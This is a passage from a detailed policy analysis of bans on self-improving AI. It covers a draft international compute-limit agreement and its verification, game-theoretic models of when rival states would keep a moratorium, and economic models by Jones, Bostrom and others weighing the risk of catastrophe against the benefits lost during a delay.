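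The jump in AI ability after a ban ends could be large. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued through a five-year ban, each chip would become 3^5, or 243, times as useful. If the computing available for one training run also doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold. Together these would give a training run almost 8,000 times the effective computing power of the last one before the ban. The true figure would probably be lower, because the ban would forbid the large experiments researchers need to find out which algorithms work at scale.

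A ban on self-improvement alone would leave a smaller gap, since human engineers could keep training and releasing better models. But once the ban was lifted, the feedback loop would begin with more capable systems and more chips than it would today. Regulators could make the jump more gradual by lifting either kind of ban in stages. They could also stop human engineers from improving the models, but that would require a much broader ban.

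### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues chose the broader ban. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, members would forbid any training run above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. Some models already exceeded this limit in 2025. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data. Smaller runs would have no oversight. People could keep using existing models, but no model could receive more than 10^23 operations of further training.

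Governments would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden group would be of limited use to anyone breaking the rules.

That protection would weaken every year if algorithms kept improving. At the rate above, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need only about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below the level that would have to be reported, and 16 chips could do the training in three days. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh. Researchers might also find a different method that needs few chips.

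For this reason the draft forbids research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their ban would stop human researchers as well as automated ones, so it would cost much more than Khanna's proposal. A legislator who wants the larger reduction in risk would have to accept that higher cost.

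Chips would be the easiest thing for inspectors to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory. At data centers, they could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find.

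Research leaves fewer traces than a data center, so the draft relies on the small number of people who can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures would probably expose a large secret project, but they might miss a handful of people working on a new method with ordinary computers.

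Members could also request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the draft requires the agreement's executive council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but neither would have proof of a violation.

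Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would deprive people of useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and end the American lead. They also concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it, and that even a signed agreement might fail.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were probably not capable enough to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let finished models keep running. That assumption is now out of date. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research work, by the company's own grading. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments must also control what it is used for, which requires more invasive inspections. An agreement signed now would therefore be harder to verify than the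 one they drafted.

### Enforcement and political backlash

Bostrom worries that governments would need a powerful apparatus to enforce a pause, and that this could push the world toward totalitarian rule. Scher and colleagues answered a similar objection before his list appeared. They accept that officials could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

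That reply compares a ban with the outcome in which people succeed in controlling superintelligence. If a legislator expects them to fail, she has less reason to fear that a few people will control it, but more reason to want a ban. A human dictatorship also falls outside the definition of catastrophe used here. She should therefore count any increase in its probability against the ban and any decrease in the ban's favor, separately from p0 and p1.

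International enforcement could also lead to war. Bostrom notes that some countries might cheat, and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Under the draft agreement, a member could sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort, even if that country had never signed. Scher and colleagues reply that states already claim a right to act in self-defense, and that written rules would make abuse less likely. They may be right, but the rules might not restrain a nuclear power whose data centers had just been bombed. Any added chance that such a war would cause human extinction should be included in p1.

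The opposite worry is that a ban might never end. Bostrom thinks a strict global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody would be free to keep developing the technology elsewhere and show that it was safe. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed ban, including a safety field with years of success. They also propose a review conference every three years. Yet their draft has no end date, and the executive council can change it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep it in force.

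If a ban came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Bostrom's timing models mostly favor a short pause after AGI exists but before its full release. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that such a system would be much harder to control once it existed. Researchers would learn more from studying a finished AGI than from guessing about one, but only if they could keep it contained.

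Several items on the list concern the campaign for a pause. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may ignore later warnings. Talk of AI's importance may intensify the race between countries, some activists may turn to violence, and AI companies may unite in self-defense and push safety researchers aside. Scher and colleagues don't discuss these risks. Bostrom, who does, also points out that a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research.

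For a legislator voting on a bill, much of this harm is part of the baseline, because the campaign has already happened. Someone deciding whether to start a campaign should give the harm more weight. Bostrom also lists recession and general pessimism. C already includes the lost income, so the legislator should add to p1 only the risk from conflict that hard times might cause.

### When rival states would keep a moratorium

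Much of the case against a ban assumes that rival countries would break it. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to identify when a country would keep a moratorium out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. The model assumes no such risk if a state that pauses wins.

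Three quantities, W, C and σ, decide the outcome. A safe win is worth 1, and W is the winner's advantage, so a state that loses safely receives 1 − W. In this model, C is the harm done by uncontrolled AI, not by a ban, measured on the same scale. A C of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The uncertainty of the technology is σ, and when it is low, the state with more capability almost always wins.

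Let r be the risk from racing, here 0.15, and let q be the probability that the other state wins when both behave alike. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C > (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

C > ((1 − r) × W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

The second threshold is usually higher because a state that pauses alone may lose the race. For two equally capable states, q is one half, and the formulas give the following values.

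| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses: C above | Pause even if the rival races: C above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so a moratorium holds only if each trusts the other to keep it. Inspections would be most useful in this range. More uncertainty about the technology or a smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds.

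A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose σ is 0.1, C is 2, the winner takes all, and one state would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway. The other state races because that is its best chance of catching up.

A government that believed there was a 15 percent chance of human extinction would surely put C above 9, and on this model it would pause whatever its rival did. Governments that race therefore probably think the danger is much smaller or give it little weight. If they thought racing carried a 1 percent risk but gave the same gain in speed, the thresholds in the first row would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. Trump's later promise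 to encourage superintelligence is evidence against this.

A ban also does worse than a pause in the model, because a state that pauses keeps developing AI carefully and can still win. In the first row, it would win 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races. A state that stopped completely could never win, and its rival's AI would be just as dangerous. Under the model's payoffs, stopping alone is therefore never the best choice, however large C is.

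Two states could still both keep a complete ban. With a winner's advantage of 1, a state that broke the ban would get an average payoff of 0.85 − 0.15 × C. If it valued a world without superintelligence at 0, the same as losing the race safely, it would keep the ban when C was above 5.7. If it valued that world at 0.5, it would keep the ban when C was above 2.3. This calculation supports a mutual ban with inspections, but not a ban by one country in the hope that others will follow.

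The model by Roussel and colleagues leaves out one possible benefit of stopping alone. It assumes that a rival that continues is exactly as careless as before, but a real rival might slow down once nobody was chasing it. Roussel and colleagues build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which describes how competition leads developers to neglect safety. They also leave out elections and additional countries, and they expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to keep.

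### The risk of standing still

Even a ban that every country obeyed wouldn't make the world safe, because state risk builds up with the time society spends at a given level of technology. As long as countries have large nuclear arsenals, for example, every year brings some chance of a nuclear war. Step risk, sometimes called transition risk, comes from moving to the next level, as when a company first runs an AI system that is able to escape.

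A state risk of extinction of 0.1 percent a year would add up to about 1 percent over ten years, 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A permanent ban could therefore avoid the step and still end in catastrophe. Bostrom lists this risk because a pause would leave people exposed for longer to today's AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce. Only the part that better AI would have removed counts against the ban, because the rest would exist without the ban too. In this example, that part could be at most 1 percentage point for a ten-year ban.

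In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use an economic model of technology in general to study how the speed of growth affects risk. If the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, faster growth lowers the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. This assumes that the danger eventually falls, since faster growth wouldn't help if every later level were just as dangerous.

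Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the risk of catastrophe might fall because richer people are willing to spend more on safety, as Jones also argues. The annual risk can then rise at first and fall later, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. But governments have to act on that willingness. If they neglect safety, growth may only bring more dangerous technology sooner.

Step risk depends on speed in another way. Suppose that doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly hazard from new steps. Society then gets through the same steps in half the time, so the total step risk stays the same. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, going faster increases the total. Let v be speed as a multiple of today's, S the state risk of passing through a dangerous period at today's speed, and K the step risk at that speed. If the yearly hazard from steps grows in proportion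 to v^a, then for small risks the total is roughly

S/v + K × v^(a − 1).

Suppose that at today's speed the period would last 20 years, with 4 points of state risk and 3 points of step risk.

| Speed | Years | State risk | Total risk if a = 1 | Total risk if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 8 points | 11 points | 9.5 points |
| Today's | 20 | 4 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| Double | 10 | 2 points | 5 points | 8 points |

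Faster is safer when a is 1, but when a is 2, today's speed is safer than half or double that speed. If most of the danger comes from the steps, slowing down can be safer. With 1 point of state risk and 6 of step risk, and a still at 2, halving the speed cuts the total from 7 points to 5.

Supporters of a ban seem to have this last case in mind. Testers need time to find faults, and if automated research produced a new model every week, they might not finish examining one before the next arrived. Doubling the speed of research could then much more than double the hazard. Opponents could reply that AI would speed up testing too. A ban would also slow AI while other technologies, such as virus engineering, continued to advance. State risk could therefore grow during the ban, though it could also stay lower than it would have been if more capable AI had helped people make weapons.

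A temporary ban postpones the step to self-improving AI, so it lowers the total danger only if the step becomes safer in the meantime. Bostrom describes a simple model by Damon Binder (2021) that gives a rule for how long to wait. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe step by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the step risk is 10 percent. If a year of safety research cuts the step risk to 9.5 percent, the chance of a safe step rises from 90 to 90.5 percent, a proportional gain of about 0.56 percent, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. If the research cuts the step risk only to 9.95 percent, the gain is about 0.06 percent, and the extra year makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

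## How much risk and how long a delay the lost benefits justify

Binder's rule weighs a safer launch against the background risk of extinction, but it leaves out the benefits people would miss during the delay. Self-improving AI could make people several times richer or let them live for centuries, and many would die during a long ban without receiving those benefits. Researchers have calculated how much risk such benefits would justify, and their answers range from about 2 percent to 97 percent, with a few assumptions accounting for most of the difference.

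### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024), Charles Jones asked when the growth that AI might bring would be worth a risk of extinction. In his model, a planner decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent, compared with about 2 percent a year in the United States over the past 150 years, but the AI also has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives until the planner switches the AI off, people keep their higher consumption permanently. Jones calls his figures for the danger "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer depends on the size of the risk.

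Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion g, here 10 percent, and brings a chance δ of losing everything, here 1 percent. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The planner should continue as long as

δ × v < g,

or v < g/δ. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, the planner should start the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to a year's consumption, and the planner should stop when v reaches 10.

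How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, the case known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Then v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v gets from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, during which the cumulative risk of extinction reaches 33 percent.

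If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can't rise above a certain level, however rich people become. Now v reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. The planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the planner should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of about 2 percent.

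Whether to start the AI depends as much on the danger as on γ, and it also depends on income. If the AI had a 2 percent chance of killing everyone each year, g/δ would be 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner shouldn't start it for any of these values of γ. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5, so she would gain from starting an AI that the average American should refuse. Jones notes that poor people would generally be more willing than rich people to take such gambles.

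In a second version of the model, society either adopts the AI and faces a one-time risk that it kills everyone immediately, or never adopts it and keeps growing at 2 percent. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10 percent | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
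| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

(In slides from 2025, Jones gives "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, which fits only the 3.)

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk, because well-being soon nears its ceiling. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also discounts later years by 1 percent a year, so discounted life expectancy is 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, with it. Longer lives alone therefore justify a risk of up to 25 percent, because a 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth about 50 years. The extra consumption adds only a few percentage points.

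So the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on medicine. A legislator who thinks self-improving AI would make people richer but not much healthier should accept only a few percent, unless she believes that a tenth doubling of income is worth as much as the first. (Jones himself finds the results of log utility unappealing.)

The planner in Jones's model cannot make the AI safer by waiting, though Jones mentions that a delay might be best if it lowered the risk. Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses in a 2024 post also called *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases where a pause was best.

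### Forty years or 1,400

Jones's calculation doubles life expectancy, while Bostrom's multiplies it by 35. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her, but she will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that people controlled could cure diseases and reverse aging.

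His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy and its median age. With superintelligence, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate the average remaining life would be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, people live longer on average with it than without it when

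(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below 97 percent. More generally, let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

The threshold is high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If medicine never solved aging and superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if all 60 years were also twice as good.

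The model assigns a value of zero to failure, as if everyone died. Some readers of the paper objected that people might survive under the permanent control of an AI, or of whoever controlled it, in conditions worse than death. If failure were as bad as success is good, at minus 1,400 years, the threshold would fall from 97 to about 49 percent. But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case a higher chance of losing control could be tolerable on his assumptions.

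All these thresholds apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they are relevant to the permanent prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill but not to a ban that ends when people know how to build the technology safely.

### When to stop waiting

For a temporary ban, the question is how long to wait. Suppose safety research lowers the probability that a launch kills everyone by a constant proportion, r, every year, and call the current probability P. If people wait one more year, each of them has a chance m0 of dying before the launch and missing a future that would have lasted 1/m1 years if the launch had succeeded. The expected loss is m0 × (1 − P)/m1 years. In return, the launch becomes safer, which is worth r × P/m1 years, and people live through the extra year itself. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the loss equals the gain. After multiplying both by m1, this is

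m0 × (1 − P) = r × P + m1,

so people should launch when the risk has fallen to

P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

With Bostrom's numbers, the annual death rate is 1/40 before advanced AI (m0) and 1/1,400 after it (m1). Suppose the risk of catastrophe, P, falls at a rate r of 0.1 per year. If P is now 50 percent, waiting another year gains each person an average of 71 years of life and loses her 17.5, so waiting is clearly better. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and when P reaches (m0 − m1)/(r + m0), which is 0.0243/0.125 or about 19 percent, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years. The risk takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall from 50 to 19 percent.

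The appendix to Bostrom's paper contains the same formula. His table gives 9.4 years for this case, because he assumes that exactly a tenth of the risk disappears each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula also reproduces nearly all the other waiting times in the version he posted online. One exception is a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. The formula gives about 31 years, but the table has 14.3, apparently repeating the entry for an 80 percent risk.

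If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the stopping point is 97 percent, the same as in the choice between now and never. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the stopping point is 69 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should launch immediately. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it is about 3 percent, which takes less than four years. The waits are longest at rates in between, when the risk falls fast enough to justify waiting but takes longer to reach the stopping point. Nobody has measured r, the number that matters most here, so a legislator has to guess it.

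The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, gives the correct average remaining life but spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of 8.2 billion people die each year, or less than 0.8 percent. With that death rate, the stopping point in the example falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the wait grows from 9.5 years to about 20. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait is between these two lengths.

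Correcting the death rate could change how someone votes on a ban. Suppose launching now would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a ban would delay the launch by ten years. At the death rate Bostrom uses, 22 percent of people would die during the delay, and the ban would shorten the average life even if it removed all the risk. At today's death rate, the ban would lengthen the average life if it cut the risk by more than about 6 percentage points.

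Even 6 points is about 70 times the 0.09 points that would justify a ban costing 1 percent of GDP. The 0.09 figure is based on lost income, while the 6-point figure rests on the assumption that everyone who died during the ban would otherwise have had a good chance of living for 1,400 years. How likely such long lives are may be the most important question about what people would lose under a ban. A ban might also delay life-extending medicine by less time than the ban lasted, since human research would continue.

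### Impatience, caution and quality of life

Bostrom then adds other things people care about, starting with impatience, which means valuing a later year less simply because it is later. This discount is separate from the chance of dying first, which the model already counts. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years in present terms, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 to 44 percent. In the timing formula, the discount rate also appears in the denominator, with m0 and r, so people should wait for a lower risk.

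If life after a launch were twice as good as life now, people would lose more by waiting, but this can shorten the wait only so much. At a discount rate of 3 percent and with a tenth of the risk disappearing each year, people facing a risk above about 34 percent should wait however good life would be afterward, because a short wait makes the launch much less likely to kill them before they can enjoy it. Impatient people prefer a later launch if AI would only make life longer, but an earlier one if it would also make life much better.

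Finally, a person may value the first extra century more than the tenth. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a γ of 0.26, which he takes from health research. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2 or 3 in Jones's model, because it applies to years of life instead of consumption. Nobody has had to choose between lifespans of several centuries, so the true figure could be higher.

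The table shows how the waiting time changes as Bostrom adds each assumption to the ones above it, with a tenth of the risk disappearing every year.

| Assumption | Initial risk of 20 percent | Initial risk of 50 percent | Initial risk of 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People count only years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| They discount later years by 3 percent | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
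| Life after AI is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are cautious about long lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These changes are fairly small, but discounting has a large effect when safety research is very slow. With a risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

### The old, the sick and the young

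An average also hides how much people's interests differ. If r is 0.1, a patient with a 10 percent chance of dying each year has a stopping point of about 50 percent under the formula, so with a 50 percent risk she should want a launch today. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so as long as the risk is falling, a launch before she gets older would not lengthen her life.

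Some philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the reply that the young deserve priority because someone who reaches 70 has already had a full life, which would favor a much longer wait. But he thinks people believe the young deserve priority mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology might remove. He notes that even in present conditions, over two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or more in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

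Giving priority to the worst off doesn't settle the question, though, because a poor child also has a strong claim and could lose 70 years of life if the launch failed. Grandparents may also prefer a safer launch for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young care about their grandparents too, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

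Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it in a controlled setting and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fast progress, and then several years at the pace from before AGI, after which progress becomes very slow.

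The stopping formula shows why this favors a short pause. If the risk halves every six months just after AGI arrives, r is about 1.4, and it is worth waiting until the risk is below 2 percent. When r falls back to 0.1, the stopping point rises to 19 percent. If the fast period has already brought the risk below 19 percent, people should launch as soon as progress slows.

On these assumptions, a year of waiting is worth more after AGI exists than before. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner and use some of the time saved for the pause. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Test results could also change how long the pause should last.

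This is an argument against banning self-improving AI now. But even if people could keep an AGI contained, someone would have to stop development at the right moment. If automated research took a system from AGI to superintelligence in a few months, the period of fast safety progress might end before a legislature could act.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on safety work. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says it is unclear which company leads, and that any lead is only a few months. Amodei's proposal would create a similar pause by law, lasting 60 to 90 days after each powerful model, without depending on any company's lead. That might cover the first weeks of very fast progress, but not the year that follows.

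Fewer people would also die during a delay if medicine lowered the death rate without help from superintelligence. If it cut the rate to a tenth of the 2.5 percent in Bostrom's model, the stopping point in the example with a 50 percent risk would fall from 19 percent to less than 2 percent, and the best wait would be about 34 years. Several readers complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He does think progress against aging would be a good reason to wait longer, but he doubts that new treatments short of that would lower death rates quickly, since clinical trials take years. This gives legislators a reason to exempt medical AI from any ban, as the draft international agreement does for drug discovery. The exemption would save lives during the ban and make a longer ban easier to justify.

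### What people want besides a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's models count only how long and how well people now alive will live. Most people also want their descendants to have a future and humanity to continue. Haggstrom expects that they would reject even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find it absurd to be asked. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but models based on years of life can't show that he is wrong.

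He also objects that the models leave out consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. A legislator who accepts this could support a ban that lasts until the public consents, even if she thinks the risk is already low enough. But legislators who pass a ban also decide for people who haven't agreed to it, including dying patients who might prefer to take the chance.

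A related problem is that the models treat a chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of the same share of people. Bostrom notes that P could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. Launching at a risk of 19 percent would then be equivalent to killing 1.6 billion people so that the others could live for centuries, and almost everyone would condemn that. A defender could answer that in Bostrom's case everyone faces the same odds and nobody dies for another person's benefit. But humanity would survive the loss of 1.6 billion people, whereas a launch could end it. Jones makes the same simplifying assumption, and he acknowledges that many people see a risk of extinction as worse than an equal individual risk of death, which would lower the risk they should accept.

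Bostrom has replied to several of these criticisms. He said the model behind the 97 percent figure isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, since it leaves out the possibility of waiting and much else. He also said he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as the correct moral view, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. In a note at the top of the online version, he advises readers not to "fixat[e] too much" on the specific numbers, and the paper states that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

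Haggstrom thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for what readers will do with his conclusions. The paper's abstract compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, without adding that the comparison suits only someone who cares just about existing people. But Haggstrom objects to how Bostrom presents the models and which question he chose to study first. These objections don't show that the calculations are wrong, given their assumptions.

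### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may come to exist. He defends his choice partly by noting that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and that they leave debts to later generations. His critics answer that governments still plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

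Even a small concern for future generations justifies a much longer delay. In the earlier example, with a 50 percent risk, an r of 0.1 and Bostrom's death rate, people who wait 9.5 years can expect to live about 900 years. If they are willing to give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely, they can wait about 20 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 7 percent. They would still live longer on average than the 700 years they could expect if they launched immediately.

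Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. She would follow Binder's rule, which uses the yearly risk of extinction from other causes instead of each person's yearly chance of dying. If that risk is 0.1 percent, the stopping point is about 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or 1 percent, and the wait is about 39 years. People now alive could then expect to live about 545 years instead of 900, because most of them would die before the launch.

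Bostrom made the best-known case for patience in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". Civilization could last for billions of years and spread to other stars, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of potential future lives, while extinction would lose all of them. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gave. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, describes the essay as the intellectual foundation for treating AI differently from other policy questions.

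The essay and the 2026 paper don't contradict each other, because they count different people. But a safer launch would be worth the 10-million-year delay only if humanity were certain to survive the wait. At the background risk of 0.1 percent a year used earlier, humanity would probably die out within a thousand years. A legislator with an impersonal view should therefore worry less about the benefits people miss during a delay than about the wars and engineered diseases that could end humanity before the launch.

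In Jones's model, giving later years more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this rise comes from his assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, the limit is 50 percent.

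These high figures also depend on the assumption that society must adopt the AI now or never have it. If society could wait and adopt a safer version later, nearly all the future generations in the model would still get the longer lives. Concern for the distant future is therefore a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban if AI can become safe, and to support a temporary one if waiting would make it safer.

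## Extreme losses and very small probabilities

Counting future generations multiplies the estimated loss from a catastrophe. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can determine the result of an expected-value calculation, and a legislator may doubt a result she reaches this way.

Suppose a ban costs $3.1 trillion, the cost of the cheaper ban priced earlier, and call that amount 1 unit. Without the ban, there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 1 unit, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10 units, and so on, with each loss ten times as large as the one before and a tenth as likely. The ban would prevent all these losses.

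| Loss (units) | Probability | Probability × loss | Expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (five more rows) | | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A loss of 1,000 units is roughly the value of every American life. If the legislator counts losses only up to that size, the expected loss is 0.4 units and the ban isn't worth its cost. Including the rows after that raises the expected loss to 1.1 units, which makes the ban worth it. But the last row represents a 1 in 100 billion chance of losing about 3 quadrillion lives, far more than all the people who have ever lived. Adding more rows would make the total grow without limit.

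If each loss were instead a hundredth as likely as the one before, the rows would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would stay near 0.11 however many rows there were. So the result depends on how fast probabilities fall as losses grow, which is very hard to observe.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of its outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. He called the result the dismal theorem.

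Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let y be the logarithm of C. On this scale, a fall to a tenth of today's level is as large as a further fall from a tenth to a hundredth. Suppose y follows a bell curve. If people knew how wide the curve was, they could treat very large falls as too improbable to affect the average much.

But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, n. The data always leave some chance that the true curve is much wider than it looks. To allow for this, people average over all the possible widths, giving more weight to those that fit the data and their earlier knowledge. Weitzman measures the strength of that earlier knowledge with a number k. The average is no longer a bell curve. It looks similar in the middle, but far from the center its height shrinks only in proportion to

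1/|y|^(n + k).

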